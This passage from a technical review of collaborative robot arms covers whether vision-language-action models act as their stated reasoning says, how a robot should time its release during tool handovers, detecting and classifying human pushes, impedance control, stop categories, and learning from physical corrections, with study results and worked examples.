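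The two results are compatible. In the experiment by Trinh and colleagues, only the inserted reasoning named the right goal. In the substitution test, the original instruction still named it, so the model could work without the reasoning. A worker should probably trust the text more about which object the arm will pick up than about when the gripper will open.

The mismatch is not universal. Karnik and colleagues also tested a driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, which did slow the car after generating text that said it would. Correcting the model's reasoning during generation cut the collision rate in difficult simulated scenes from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent.

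Even when a model's stated reasoning matches its action, that reasoning may not have produced the action. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the model decided. In 200 driving samples from the Alpamayo family, further training often improved the planned path even where a human judge saw no improvement in the reasoning. They propose changing the circumstance the model gives as its reason and checking whether the action changes. If a car changes lanes "because of a fallen tree", it should stay in its lane when the tree is gone. If the workbench arm goes to the worker's right hand "because the left is holding a screw", an engineer can take the screw away and see whether the arm still goes to the right hand.

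A robot's actions can also be made to match its stated plan. Wu and colleagues had their model generate ten candidate action sequences, simulated each one, and used a second model to find one that fulfilled the written plan. This raised success by 8 per cent on familiar tasks and by up to 15 per cent on new combinations of them. But the robot was working in a simulator, and they predicted the outcomes with copies of that simulator. A robot at a real bench would have no perfect copy of its surroundings to use.

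For a few important signals, an integrator could simply make the signal a condition of the action. If the controller keeps the gripper closed until a "releasing" lamp has been on for half a second, an unlit lamp reliably means that the policy can't release the screwdriver yet. This works regardless of what leads the policy to release it, but adds half a second to every handover.

### Can a signal make people less careful?

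A misleading signal is most dangerous when people have learned to rely on it, though the evidence for this is indirect. When the robot used the gaze that made people reach sooner, they began reaching, on average, just before its arm had stopped. Moon and colleagues warn that grabbing an object before the robot is ready to release it can be unsafe. In Admoni and colleagues' experiment, the delayed release made people more likely to follow the robot's gaze, even when this led them to do something counterintuitive.

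In the headset study, the headset may have given people false confidence. Wearers rated their ability to notice unexpected changes at 3.0 on a five-point scale, on average, against 2.5 for phone users, yet they noticed no more of them. With 30 people, the difference in confidence could easily be chance (p = 0.09). A proper test would give people a signal that is right many times and then wrong once. Neither Qu and colleagues nor Moon and colleagues did that. Until someone does, an integrator has no good reason to relax a force limit or a separation distance because the robot announces its moves.

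### Agreeing on what the signals mean

A worker who moves between robots from different makers may also find that the same signal means different things. The HRI4Humanoids working group is trying to agree on terms and technical specifications for the social behaviour of humanoid robots. In its survey, *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots*, the group asks experts about seven kinds of signal: distance, touch, eye movement, pointing, body movement, sound (including tone of voice) and timing. Indicator lamps and projected paths have no category of their own. The work is at an early stage, and the group also asks whether experts agree with ISO's definition of a humanoid.

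## What makes a handover work, and when should the robot let go?

Once the worker and the robot are both holding the screwdriver, the robot has to decide when to open its gripper. If it opens too early, the screwdriver falls, and if it opens too late, the worker has to tug at it. A rule that makes one of these errors rarer usually makes the other more common.

### From the request to the withdrawal

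*Object Handovers*, a review by Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues (2020), divides a handover into two phases. In the first, the giver and receiver agree to the handover, the giver grasps the object and brings it over, and the receiver reaches for it. The second begins when the receiver first touches the object and ends when the giver has let go completely and can withdraw.

The worker may start the handover by asking for the screwdriver, or the robot may start it by offering the screwdriver because the panel is ready. Two people handing over an object usually meet about midway between them, and a heavier object makes the exchange longer but doesn't move the meeting point. At the workbench, the arm would stop about half a metre short of the worker under the distance rule, so the exchange has to rely on a monitored standstill or on force limits.

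The review found that few robots communicated anything during a handover, and that most let go when they detected a pull. Most also took the object to a fixed or pre-planned place. Nearly all the experiments used one type of object, and few asked the receiver to do anything with it afterwards. Researchers have since worked on all of this, but they have made slower progress on letting go than on choosing and presenting the object.

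### Working out which tool the worker wants

A robot that takes requests, instead of bringing tools in a programmed order, has to work out what the person wants. *Multimodal Human-Intent Modeling for Contextual Robot-to-Human Handovers of Arbitrary Objects* (Chen, Avula and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this by combining speech with gaze. Users looked at a screen showing a table of household objects, some of them near-duplicates, while a camera estimated where on the screen they were looking. The system picked the right object 48 per cent of the time from its name alone, 83 per cent from gaze alone and 96 per cent from both.

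The name did badly partly because it didn't distinguish a red flashlight from a blue one, and a fuller description might have done better. Gaze could distinguish identical objects only if they were about 4 to 5 cm apart. It also required a screen in a known position, which a worker bent over a panel wouldn't be facing.

*Intent-Handover* (Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues, 2025) lets people name a purpose instead of an object, as in "I want to cut paper". In 150 trials with 30 people, the system correctly identified the object and the part the person would want to hold 88 per cent of the time. It then delivered the object in 83 per cent of those cases, so 73 per cent of requests succeeded. Most of the wrong choices happened when several objects on the table suited the request. A handover took 11.3 seconds on average, including 2.5 seconds to interpret the request. A button would be quicker and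 more reliable for a screwdriver that a worker needs every few minutes.

A robot can also use a person's gestures to decide what to hand over and when to let go. *GIVE* (2026) describes a VLA model, trained on 270 demonstrations, that picks up the object a person points at, waits for an open palm and releases the object above it. This largely avoids the stage where both parties hold the object, but it is a poor way to deliver a pointed tool.

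### Which end faces the worker

Ortenzi and colleagues point out that someone about to drive a screw takes the screwdriver by its handle, so the giver should hold it by the metal shaft. This also keeps the tip away from the receiver's hand.

In a scripted application, which end of a screwdriver the robot offers depends largely on the rack. If the screwdrivers stand in holes with only their handles showing, the gripper has to take the handle, so the robot offers the worker the tip. If the rack supports the handles and leaves the shafts clear, the gripper can take the shaft every time and offer the handle.

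A robot that chooses its own grasp needs rules for how to hold an object it is handing over. Zhang and colleagues tested two rules by switching them off separately and together, and asking 30 participants to rate each version from 1 to 7. Without the rule that left the handle free, the average rating for the robot's competence fell from 5.8 to 5.0. Without the rule that kept the gripper away from the person's hand, perceived safety fell from 6.1 to 4.7. Comfort fell significantly only when both rules were off, probably because people can adjust their hand to an awkwardly presented object.

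In *LLM-Handover*, Tulbure, Zurbrügg and colleagues (2025) used a large language model to work out which part of an object the receiver would need for the next task. Their robot succeeded in 83 per cent of hardware trials, and participants preferred its handovers in 86 per cent of cases.

A tool may have several correct grips. A person holds a claw hammer one way to strike a nail and another way to pull one out. To account for this, *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (Scheidemann, Tulbure and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to produce pictures of hands using the tool. The robot compares the hand in each picture with the receiver's actual hand, chooses the closest match, and keeps adjusting the tool's position as the hand moves.

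Twelve people took a mug, a ladle, a screwdriver, a hammer and a paintbrush from this robot and used each one immediately. They did so without adjusting their grip in 2.67 times as many handovers as with an earlier system that oriented objects by simpler rules, and ten of the twelve thought the new system understood the task better. The participants' ratings of the two systems for timing, predictability, and safety and comfort did not differ significantly.

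### How people let go

When two fingertips hold an object by friction, each must press with a force of at least L/(2μ), where L is the load and μ is the coefficient of friction. A 0.8 kg baton has a load of 7.8 N. With μ = 0.5, each of the giver's fingers must press with at least 7.8 N while the giver carries the whole baton, and at least 3.9 N once the receiver has taken half the weight.

Human givers loosen their grip in roughly this way. Khanna, Björkman and Smith (2023), in *Data-driven Grip Force Variation in Robot-Human Handovers*, cite an earlier baton experiment in which givers' grip force fell linearly with the share of the load they still carried. Ortenzi and colleagues add that this relationship doesn't hold when either person is carrying very little of the weight, and that givers grip harder than they need to. In their account, the giver keeps the object safe while the receiver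 controls the timing.

*A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers* (Khanna, Björkman and Smith, 2023) provides the largest set of measurements here. It recorded 26 people, in 13 pairs, passing a baton with built-in force sensors 8,672 times. The transfer time ran from the receiver's first contact to the giver's final release. Averaged over the pairs, it was 0.48 seconds with the 0.8 kg baton, 0.56 seconds when added weights brought the baton to 1.8 kg, and 0.58 seconds when the giver's eyes were closed.

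Receivers also pulled harder on the heavier baton, though not in proportion to its weight. They pulled harder on the lighter one when the giver's eyes were closed. A robot that has only a force sensor is much like a giver with closed eyes, so some extra delay and resistance may be normal for it.

The order of events matters for the design of a release rule. In these recordings, the receiver's grip became stronger than the giver's before the load shifted from one to the other. By the time a robot's wrist sensor shows that the person is carrying the object, the person should already have a good grip on it. Waiting for this signal is therefore fairly safe, but it means letting go later than a person would. To keep the transfer near half a second, the gripper would then have to open faster than a human hand. (The paper recommends a longer release time here, which is probably a slip.)

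The 26 participants were aged 14 to 28, 22 were male, and all used the same fingertip grip. The half-second is a reasonable target for a robot, but it may not apply to a gloved worker reaching sideways for a tool.

### Letting go at a fixed pull

The simplest rule is to open the gripper when the receiver pulls hard enough. In *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023), the threshold was a pull of 3 N along the direction of the handover, about the weight of a 300 g object. If nobody pulled that hard within 10 seconds of the robot's request to take the object, the gripper opened anyway.

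The study involved 68 people who had never physically interacted with the robot. Some pulled the object free within three seconds of touching it. Others held it with little or no pull while they worked out how the robot would release it, then pulled harder. Others never pulled hard enough, so they got the object only when the timer ran out. Some of these people told the robot to let go.

Over repeated handovers, 48 of the 68 people also changed how they took objects. Of those, 27 switched between pulling the object and merely holding it, and some switched between using one hand and two.

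These handovers happened after the robot had failed at part of its task and asked the person to take the object back. The failures may have made people more cautious, but the study had no comparison group without failures, so its results don't separate the effect of failures from that of practice. A worker who has just seen the arm fumble a screwdriver may well hold the next one more tentatively, which is when a gripper with a fixed release threshold is most likely to stay closed.

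Lowering the threshold helps a hesitant receiver but makes it easier for an accidental knock to open the gripper. The 10-second timer keeps the gripper from staying closed indefinitely, but it opens the gripper whether or not anyone has a firm hold. In this study, a wide base on the gripper kept the objects from falling, but it would not support a screwdriver held by the end of its shaft.

### Letting go as the load shifts

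A robot can instead imitate human givers by loosening its grip as the receiver takes more of the weight. This needs a gripper with fine control of its force. For a gripper without it, Li, Shao and Hsu (2026), in *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover*, used a simplified version that opens completely when

upward force from the person ≥ max(0.8 × weight, 0.5 N).

The required force varies a lot between objects, so a robot following this rule tends to drop light objects and hold on to heavy ones. The force is about 0.8 N for a 100 g screwdriver, so a hand that bumps the handle from below could open the gripper. For a 2 kg power drill, it is about 16 N, and someone who has a firm hold on the drill but is waiting for the robot to let go may never lift that hard.

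### Learning the release from human handovers

Both of these rules use only part of what a wrist sensor measures. For their data-set paper, Khanna and colleagues trained a neural network on the forces and torques in all directions over the previous 0.83 seconds. It learned to recognise when a human giver would start to let go.

Twenty people then took objects from a robot that used this network, a pull threshold or a load-share rule. With the baton it had been trained on, the network detected handovers sooner than the other two and shortened the transfer. Nineteen of the twenty people ranked the network the most natural. Khanna and colleagues have also trained a second network to predict how a human giver's grip would weaken over the next 0.58 seconds. Its predictions were close to the forces recorded from two pairs of people whose handovers were not in the training data, but the researchers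 had not yet tried the network on a robot.

The speed advantage applies to a familiar baton. Li and colleagues object that such networks learn the deliberate movements in their training data, such as an upward pull, and may fail when someone takes an object differently. The third row of this table is based on that objection, not on measured errors.

| Release rule | Likely to drop the object when | Likely to hold on when |
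|---|---|---|
| Fixed pull | someone knocks or briefly tugs it | the receiver holds without pulling |
| Load share | a hand pushes up on a light object | the receiver doesn't lift a heavy one enough |
| Network trained on human handovers | a bump resembles a real handover | the object or the way of taking it is unfamiliar |

### Testing the receiver's grip

Li and colleagues argue that all these rules share the weakness of making the robot wait passively for a force. A hand pushing up from below and a hand gripping firmly can produce identical readings. So when their robot detects contact, it moves the object slightly up and down and measures how the person's hand responds.

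If u is the vertical speed the robot attempts, with upward positive, the model of the person's force f has a separate slope for each direction:

f = w₊u when u > 0, and f = w₋u when u < 0.

A hand resting under the object resists downward but not upward movement, so w₊ is close to zero, while a firm grip resists both. The robot keeps updating its estimates of the two slopes and its uncertainty about them, and chooses the movements that should reduce that uncertainty most. It lets go when the model indicates, with 99 per cent confidence, that the person can support half the object's weight and push with 0.5 N in either direction.

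Twelve blindfolded people each took ten objects under each of three rules. The 30 objects varied widely in shape and weight. Three judges, who didn't know which rule was in use, watched videos of the handovers and decided whether the person had a firm grip when the robot let go.

| Release rule | Success rate | Workload (lower is better) | Usability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any force above 1 N | 67.5% | 28.9 | 67.9 |
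| Load share | 65.0% | 39.3 | 56.5 |
| Small test movements | 97.5% | 34.6 | 63.5 |

With the 1 N rule, the robot often let go at the first touch. With the load-share rule, participants complained that it dropped a toothbrush too soon and wouldn't release bulky, heavy objects even after several attempts. Both errors would be expected from that rule's formula.

The success rates strongly support testing the grip, but the questionnaires are less favourable. People rated the 1 N rule as slightly less work and slightly more usable, even though it failed about a third of the time. The 1 N rule was fast, whereas one participant complained that the test movements sometimes took too long. The blindfolds also made the simple rules look worse than they would if people could see the gripper opening and catch the object. Grip testing is limited to rigid objects, and a strong sideways push can produce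 a false result.

When a workbench robot hands over the same screwdriver all day, the integrator knows the tool's weight and how the gripper holds it, so a simple threshold should do better than it did across 30 objects.

### When a learned policy decides

A VLA model can learn when to let go along with the rest of the task. In *Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover*, Marra, Berti and colleagues (2026) trained one to hand over a box with a humanoid robot's two hands. The training data came from eight people who took the box while an operator controlled the robot remotely. The data included misleading contact, such as pulls in the wrong direction, before the real pull.

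The full version gave the model a summary of the previous 0.9 seconds of force on the robot's fingertips and added a separate controller that made the arms yield when someone pulled. Ten new people tested this version and two others, each with one of these additions removed, in 300 trials. The robot was supposed to release the box in half the trials and, in the other half, keep hold of it through 30 seconds of touches, taps, short tugs or pushes in the wrong direction.

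| Version | Correct outcome | Median delay before release | Peak pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch history and yielding arms | 93% | 1.70 s | 4.07 N |
| Yielding arms only | 54% | 2.35 s | 4.67 N |
| Touch history only | 82% | 2.00 s | 4.74 N |

Without touch, the robot often let go of the box when someone was only holding it, and passed that test in 10 per cent of trials. When the arms didn't yield, people sometimes pulled the box out before the hands had opened. The box fell in 4 per cent of those trials and never fell with the other versions.

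The touch history mattered because the force of a pull didn't show whether the person meant to take the object. In one trial, the person gave two short tugs that peaked at 3.8 N and lasted about 0.2 seconds, and the robot held on. It let go when the person pulled just as hard for about 1.5 seconds. A robot set to let go at 3 N would have opened its gripper at the first tug. Even the full version succeeded in only 60 per cent of the trials with short, sharp pulls.

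The drawback is a release delay of 1.7 seconds, more than three times the length of a whole transfer between two people. Some of the delay probably comes from the training demonstrations, in which the operator waited about a second before releasing after each person announced a real pull. The policy also carries out eight actions, or 0.8 seconds of movement, before it takes in new sensor readings. Demonstrations with quicker releases and more frequent updates might shorten the delay, but they could also bring back some of the false releases.

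This is encouraging evidence that a learned policy can decide when to let go, but it comes from a test with one box and ten people. Many newer systems don't try to learn this decision. Zhang and colleagues' robot, for example, uses a large model to interpret the request but then lets go at a preset force, much like the robots in the 2020 review.

### The force at the workbench

With a 3 N threshold, the worker would feel only slight resistance before the robot let go of the screwdriver. That force is well below the contact limits, so a normal release is not a safety problem.

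If the robot refuses to let go, the worker may try to pull the screwdriver free. Suppose each of the gripper's two fingers presses on the shaft with 40 N and the coefficient of friction is 0.3. The worker would have to pull with 24 N. When the screwdriver came loose, the worker might jerk an elbow into the frame or a colleague. Arms that yield a little, as in Marra and colleagues' experiment, make such a struggle less likely.

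An integrator could reduce both errors by having the robot let go only when the worker pulls along the handle for a few tenths of a second. A knock would usually be too short or in the wrong direction. Workers would have to learn to pull, because a new worker may just hold the handle and wait.

### If the worker looks away

A worker who glances at the panel while reaching may brush the handle, grasp the gripper or hold the screwdriver without pulling. The blindfold experiment is the closest evidence for this case, and it favours testing the worker's grip rather than releasing at a simple threshold. If the worker never takes hold, the arm should return the screwdriver to the rack instead of letting go after a set time.

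Distraction may be a bigger problem when the worker hands the screwdriver back, because the robot's fingers then have to close next to the worker's. Yang, Paxton and colleagues (2020), in *Human Grasp Classification for Reactive Human-to-Robot Handovers*, built a robot that recognises how someone is holding a small block and approaches from a direction that should avoid their fingers. If the block moves too far, the robot stops and plans again. But it makes the final grasp without checking, because the gripper can obstruct the camera's view.

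Nine people handed blocks to a robot in three rounds. The robot's grasps succeeded 67 per cent of the time when people held the blocks however they liked, and 90 per cent after the researchers had shown them five suitable ways to hold them. When the same people were counting faces in a music video, the rate fell back to 68 per cent, so in this small group distraction cancelled the benefit of the demonstration. Several people complained of pinched fingers, and one reported having to look at the robot about every ten seconds.

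People who hand over an object without looking also tend to hold on longer, as the baton recordings showed, so a robot that pulls at the usual moment will meet more resistance. Ortenzi and colleagues describe an alternative, the indirect handover, in which the giver puts the object down and the receiver picks it up. A worker busy with the panel could drop the screwdriver into a tray, and the arm could collect it once the worker's hand was clear.

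## How can a person correct a robot by pushing, stopping or telling it?

If the arm holds the panel 2 cm too far to the right, the worker can correct it most quickly by pushing it to the left. The controller then has to classify the push. It may be an accident, in which case the arm should yield or stop. It may be an instruction, either for this panel only or for every panel that follows. Or the force may just come from the screwdriver pressing on the panel, in which case the arm should resist it.

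Factories usually set the arm to stop as soon as it detects a collision, without further analysis, according to *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024). This protects the worker but also prevents anyone from nudging the panel into place.

### Detecting a push

An arm can detect a push without touch-sensitive skin. Its controller has a model of the arm's weight and inertia, so it can calculate the torque that each joint needs for the motion it is making. If the motors are supplying a different torque, something else must be pushing:

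external torque = torque the motion requires − torque the motors supply.

The calculation needs each joint's acceleration, which is hard to measure cleanly, so many controllers instead compare the arm's momentum with the momentum that the motors and gravity should have given it. *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* (Lippi, Gillini and colleagues, 2021) uses this method with a gain of 50 per second. Its estimate therefore lags a sudden push by about 20 milliseconds, which is too late to reduce the first peak of force on a free hand.

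Controllers usually report a contact when the estimated external torque at a joint exceeds a threshold. A push of 10 newtons half a metre from a joint produces a torque of 5 newton-metres there, so the threshold must be lower than that to detect the push. But if the threshold is too low, an error in the model, such as an underestimate of a panel's weight, looks like a push.

The joint torques also show roughly where the contact is. A push on one link of the arm produces no torque in the joints further out, so the outermost joint that registers a torque indicates which link someone touched. *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator* (2022) points out that this can fail, because a joint can't detect a force parallel to its own axis.

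### Telling an accident from an instruction

A robot can distinguish an intended contact from an unintended collision mainly by how fast the force changes. *Multimodal Contact Detection using Auditory and Force Features* (2020) describes earlier work which found that force changes faster in a collision. A pair of filters, one for slow changes and one for faster ones, can therefore separate the two.

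More recent systems learn from examples to distinguish intentional from accidental contact. Mohammadi Amin, Rezayati and colleagues (2020), in *A Mixed-Perception Approach for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration in Industrial Automation*, designed a network that uses the joints' torques, positions and speeds to determine whether a contact was intentional and which of two links it was on. Lippi and colleagues used one network to detect contact and another to classify it. They trained both on contacts made by one person, then tested them on that person and four others.

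| Who touched the robot | Correct on whether there was contact | Correct on accidental or deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| The person in the training data | 94% | 89% |
| Four new people | 89% | 82% |

The networks gave an answer every 20 milliseconds, and some of their errors were only delays at the start of a contact. But in one demonstration, the system took up to a second to recognise a deliberate push, and an arm moving at 0.24 m/s can travel 24 cm in that time. *A Distributed Multi-Modal Sensing Approach for Human Activity Recognition* (2026) also found that most of its errors were delays. Its system did worse on pulling, squeezing and pushing, which are the actions a worker would use to correct an arm.

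When Lippi and colleagues' robot classifies a contact as accidental, it backs away until it is about 0.4 m from the person. If the contact was a deliberate shove, the robot may take the panel with it. If the robot mistakes an accident for an instruction, it yields to the push, which is fairly harmless unless it also learns from the push.

An error rate of 18 per cent is far too high for a PL d safety function. A classifier can reasonably select between responses that are all safe, such as stopping and yielding, while the force and speed limits remain in place regardless of its output.

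### Telling a push from a load

A worker leaning on a panel held by a robot arm can produce the same downward force as a heavier panel. The arm should yield to the worker but support the heavier panel, so confusing the two is a serious mistake. *Multimodal Interaction Estimation for Contact-Aware Adaptive Impedance Control* (Jaszczuk, Perdikaris and Figueroa, 2026) combines the last quarter of a second of force readings with a 3D camera's view of the scene. The researchers tested the system on a real arm with three people and about an hour of data, and compared it with a method that applies thresholds to force alone.

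| Situation | Force thresholds | Force and camera |
|---|---|---|
| Load only | 100% | 99% |
| Pushes in various directions | 82% | 88% |
| Vertical push | 40% | 91% |
| Vertical push while carrying a load | 54% | 95% |
| Hands close to the arm but not touching | 100% | 96% |
| All situations | 81% | 92% |

The camera helped most with vertical pushes, where force readings are ambiguous. It also caused a few false alarms when hands were nearby but not touching the arm, and at a workbench hands would constantly be nearby. Training in simulation alone gave 38 per cent accuracy on the real arm, while less than seven minutes of real data was enough for 91 per cent. An integrator could plausibly collect that much at each new bench.

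None of this separates a corrective shove from the force of driving a screw, because the worker causes both. Lippi and colleagues record the forces of a task a few times while nobody touches the robot, then subtract the expected forces before looking for human contact. This worked when the robot wiped a table, but people don't drive screws with the same force each time. A simpler solution is to fit a handle to the arm's wrist and count only pushes on the handle as corrections.

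### Yielding to a push

Once the controller has decided to yield, it needs a rule for how far. Impedance control, which Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, describe as the most common approach to physical interaction, makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its planned path. If x is the gripper's position, x_r is its planned position and F is the person's push, then

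M(ẍ − ẍ_r) + B(ẋ − ẋ_r) + K(x − x_r) = F.

M is the inertia the person feels, B is the damping and K is the stiffness of the spring. Under a steady push of force F, the arm settles F/K from its path, because only the spring term remains.

With a stiffness of 500 N/m, the worker can move the panel 2 cm by pushing with 10 N, but a screwdriver that slips and pushes sideways with 30 N would move it 6 cm. Limiting that movement to 1 mm would require a stiffness of 30,000 N/m, and the worker would then have to push with 600 N to move the panel 2 cm.

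The stiffness can differ by direction, so the arm could be stiff towards the frame and soft along it. The stiffness can also change over time. Jaszczuk and colleagues' controller keeps the robot on its path when it detects a load and makes the robot less stiff when it detects a person, which could let the arm hold the panel firmly until someone takes the handle.

The arm returns to its planned path when the worker lets go, however soft the spring is. If that path puts the panel in the wrong place, the worker has to hold it in the right place until the job is done.

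### Guiding the arm by hand

Removing the spring solves this, because the arm then stays where the person leaves it. For deliberate contact, Lippi and colleagues use

Mẍ + Dẋ = F,

with M = 5 kg and D = 100 N·s/m. A steady push of 20 N moves the gripper at 0.2 m/s, and when the push ends, the arm slows to a stop within a fraction of a second. The response also depends on where the person pushes. A push on the gripper moves the gripper, while a push further up moves the elbow and leaves the gripper where it is. The worker could use this to get the elbow out of the way without disturbing the panel.

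Hand-guided control is the industrial version of correcting a robot by pushing it. Hartmann and colleagues report that Part 1 of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 treats hand-guided control as an integrated safety function.

Hand guiding commonly uses an enabling device, a three-position switch that the worker must hold in the middle position for the arm to move. Letting go or squeezing harder stops the arm, because a frightened person may do either. The switch also makes it clear whether a push is intentional, since someone who bumps into the arm is not holding the switch. However, it takes up a hand, so a worker with a screwdriver in one hand and a screw in the other cannot use it.

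### Stopping

IEC 60204-1, the standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop.

| Category | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The power to the motors is cut at once, and the brakes stop the arm |
| 1 | The motors bring the arm to rest, then the power is cut |
| 2 | The motors bring the arm to rest and stay powered |

An emergency stop button triggers a category 0 or category 1 stop, while a safeguard such as a floor scanner triggers a protective stop. A monitored standstill resembles a category 2 stop. Hartmann and colleagues list a restart interlock, which keeps a stopped arm from starting again too soon, among the functions that the 2025 edition added.

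A stop takes effect quickly: an arm moving at 0.24 m/s stops within about 5 cm, given the 0.15-second reaction time and 2.5 m/s² braking used earlier for separation distances. Stopping is also the only correction that means the same thing whatever the robot is doing.

But stopping isn't always enough. If the panel has trapped a finger against the frame, an arm that stops with its brakes on may keep pressing. If the gripper needs power to stay closed, cutting the power may drop the panel. The 2025 edition requires the arm to hold a safe position when the power fails, but the integrator is responsible for the gripper and for providing a way to free someone who is trapped. Stopping the robot also doesn't show it what was wrong, so it may make the same mistake after a restart.

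### Learning from a push

*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat a push as evidence of what the person wants. People usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so the robot should change its plan for the rest of the task instead of returning to the old one.

In this method, the robot chooses the path with the lowest score. The score is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of the path such as its length or its height above the table. The robot has a list of the features but not the weights the person would give them.

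First, the robot converts the push into a complete path. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push and spreads the change smoothly over the neighbouring points, on the assumption that the person wanted something like the result. Then it compares the features of the two paths and updates its weights:

new weights = old weights − a × (features of the corrected path − features of its own path).

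The learning rate *a* sets how much one correction changes the weights. The rule appears in this form in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020). The 2017 paper has a plus sign because it uses rewards instead of costs.

The rule follows from an assumption like the one behind legible motion, that people are exponentially less likely to choose a path the higher its cost. If the robot also assumes that its current weights are roughly right, the most probable new weights θ are those that maximise

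−θ · (change in features) − |θ − θ_old|² / 2a.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the update.

Suppose the workbench arm carries the screwdriver 0.5 m above the bench and has a weight of 0 on height. The worker pushes it down to 0.3 m. With a = 0.5, the new weight is

0 − 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.5) = 0.1.

Height now has a cost, so the robot plans a lower path, by an amount that depends on its other costs. If those equal half the square of the distance from 0.5 m, the height with the lowest total cost is 0.5 minus the weight, or 0.4 m. A second push to 0.3 m raises the weight to 0.15 and lowers the path to 0.35 m, so each push halves the remaining error. With a = 1, one push would be enough. With a = 2, the arm would drop to 0.1 m, and a push back up to 0.3 m would then return it to 0.5 m.

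### Did people prefer it?

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with 10 people, all with technical backgrounds. A robot arm carried a cup, and participants had to make the arm keep the cup upright, carry it closer to the table or keep it away from a laptop. They did each task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that used impedance control and returned to its original path.

People pushed the learning robot with significantly less force and for less time, and its path was closer to the one they wanted. They also rated both robots from 1 (worst) to 7 (best).

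| Rating | Returned to its path | Learned from pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what the person wanted | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Needed little correction | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| Worked with the person | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Responded to corrections as expected | 4.9 | 4.7 |

The learning robot was no more predictable. One participant said that after a hard push it would sometimes "fall into another mode" and then do things correctly. This could be a problem at a workbench, because a robot that changes its plan after a push may move in a way the worker hasn't seen before.

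The result is convincing but narrow. The robot had only two features in each task, and one of them was always the feature that needed correcting, so it never had to work out what the push was meant to correct. The researchers also chose the goals and showed participants the desired path beforehand, whereas real workers may have only a vague idea of the path they want.

### Learning one feature at a time

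A person who pushes a cup down often tilts it as well. The rule above would change the weights for both height and tilt, and the person would have to undo the change to tilt. Losey and colleagues tested a version that updates only the feature that changed most. In a simulation where a clumsy person kept pulling the cup towards their body, the average number of time steps in which the person made a correction fell from 5.2 to 3.6 with this version.

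They then compared the two versions with 12 people. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, learning one feature at a time gave final weights closer to the right ones. When only the height was wrong, the robot that learned one feature at a time was better at leaving the angle alone but worse at learning the height. People thought they had less to undo with this version, but they spent no less time or force correcting the robot.

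Both versions treat each push separately. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues that this loses information, because people's corrections during a complicated task are connected. A worker might first pull the panel back to clear a bolt and then push it to the left. From the pull alone, the robot might wrongly conclude that the worker wants the panel further from the frame.

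### Corrections the robot has no feature for

A robot that only has features for path length and height cannot represent "keep the blade pointing away from me". If a worker twists the gripper to turn the blade, the gripper will probably also move up or down a little, and the robot will learn something false about height.

Bobu and colleagues' solution is to have the robot estimate how well its features explain a push. It calculates the smallest push that would have changed the features by the same amount, then compares this with the actual push. Its confidence is proportional to

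1 / (|actual push|² − |smallest push|²).

Suppose height is the only feature. If the worker pushes down with 10 N and sideways with 1 N, the smallest push with the same effect on height is 10 N straight down, and the difference between the squares of the two forces is 1. If the worker pushes down with 2 N and sideways with 10 N, the worker evidently wants something other than a change in height. The difference is then 100, so the robot's confidence is a hundred times lower.

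The robot converts this confidence into a probability that its features explain the correction, and scales the update accordingly. At a probability of 0.1, the height weight in the earlier example would rise to only about 0.01.

In a study with 12 people, this method did significantly better than the ordinary rule when the robot lacked the relevant feature, and no worse when the robot had it. Without the feature, the robot avoids learning the wrong thing but still doesn't do what the person wants, so someone has to notice that it isn't responding and add the feature.

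The check can also be wrong. In a related experiment, people guided the arm by hand to show it how to keep a cup away from their body. The robot had no feature for this. From one starting position, some of the paths also stayed clear of a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that people cared about the laptop. Demonstrations that passed over the laptop removed much of that confidence. A worker who always corrects the arm from the same side of the bench may never give it such a demonstration.

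### Correcting a learned policy by hand

These methods need a short list of features whose weights a push can change. A VLA model has no such list, because its behaviour depends on all its parameters together.

A push can still move an arm that a learned policy controls. In *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) report that the learning methods they surveyed mostly output target positions, forces or stiffnesses rather than motor torques. A conventional controller then carries out these targets, and it can yield to a push whatever the policy commands. Jaszczuk and colleagues ran their controller beneath a policy trained by imitation, and the robot could then carry loads the policy had never been trained on.

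After a person pushes the arm, a policy that works only from camera images will probably bring it back, much as impedance control does. It has no direct measurement of the push, and the images show only that the arm is suddenly in the wrong place. Training on touch can help, as the box handovers in the previous section showed, but Zhang and colleagues note that data on physical contact are scarce, especially on failures and near misses.

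### Taking over

A person can also correct a robot by taking control of it, finishing the difficult part and saving the recording as training data. This adds examples of how to recover from mistakes, which are scarce in imitation learning because demonstrators rarely make mistakes.

Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell described the standard remedy, called DAgger, in 2011. The policy runs, an expert supplies the right action for the situations the policy gets into, and the policy is retrained on the enlarged data set. Later versions let the expert decide when to take over, which is more practical with a physical robot.

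Takeovers can work well. In 2024, Jianlan Luo and colleagues at Berkeley trained robot arms on assembly and other precise tasks by trial and error, with a person stepping in when the arm got into trouble. After one to two and a half hours of training per task, the arms succeeded almost every time. On average, they succeeded twice as often as policies trained by imitation and worked 1.8 times faster. These were small policies for single tasks, not VLA models.

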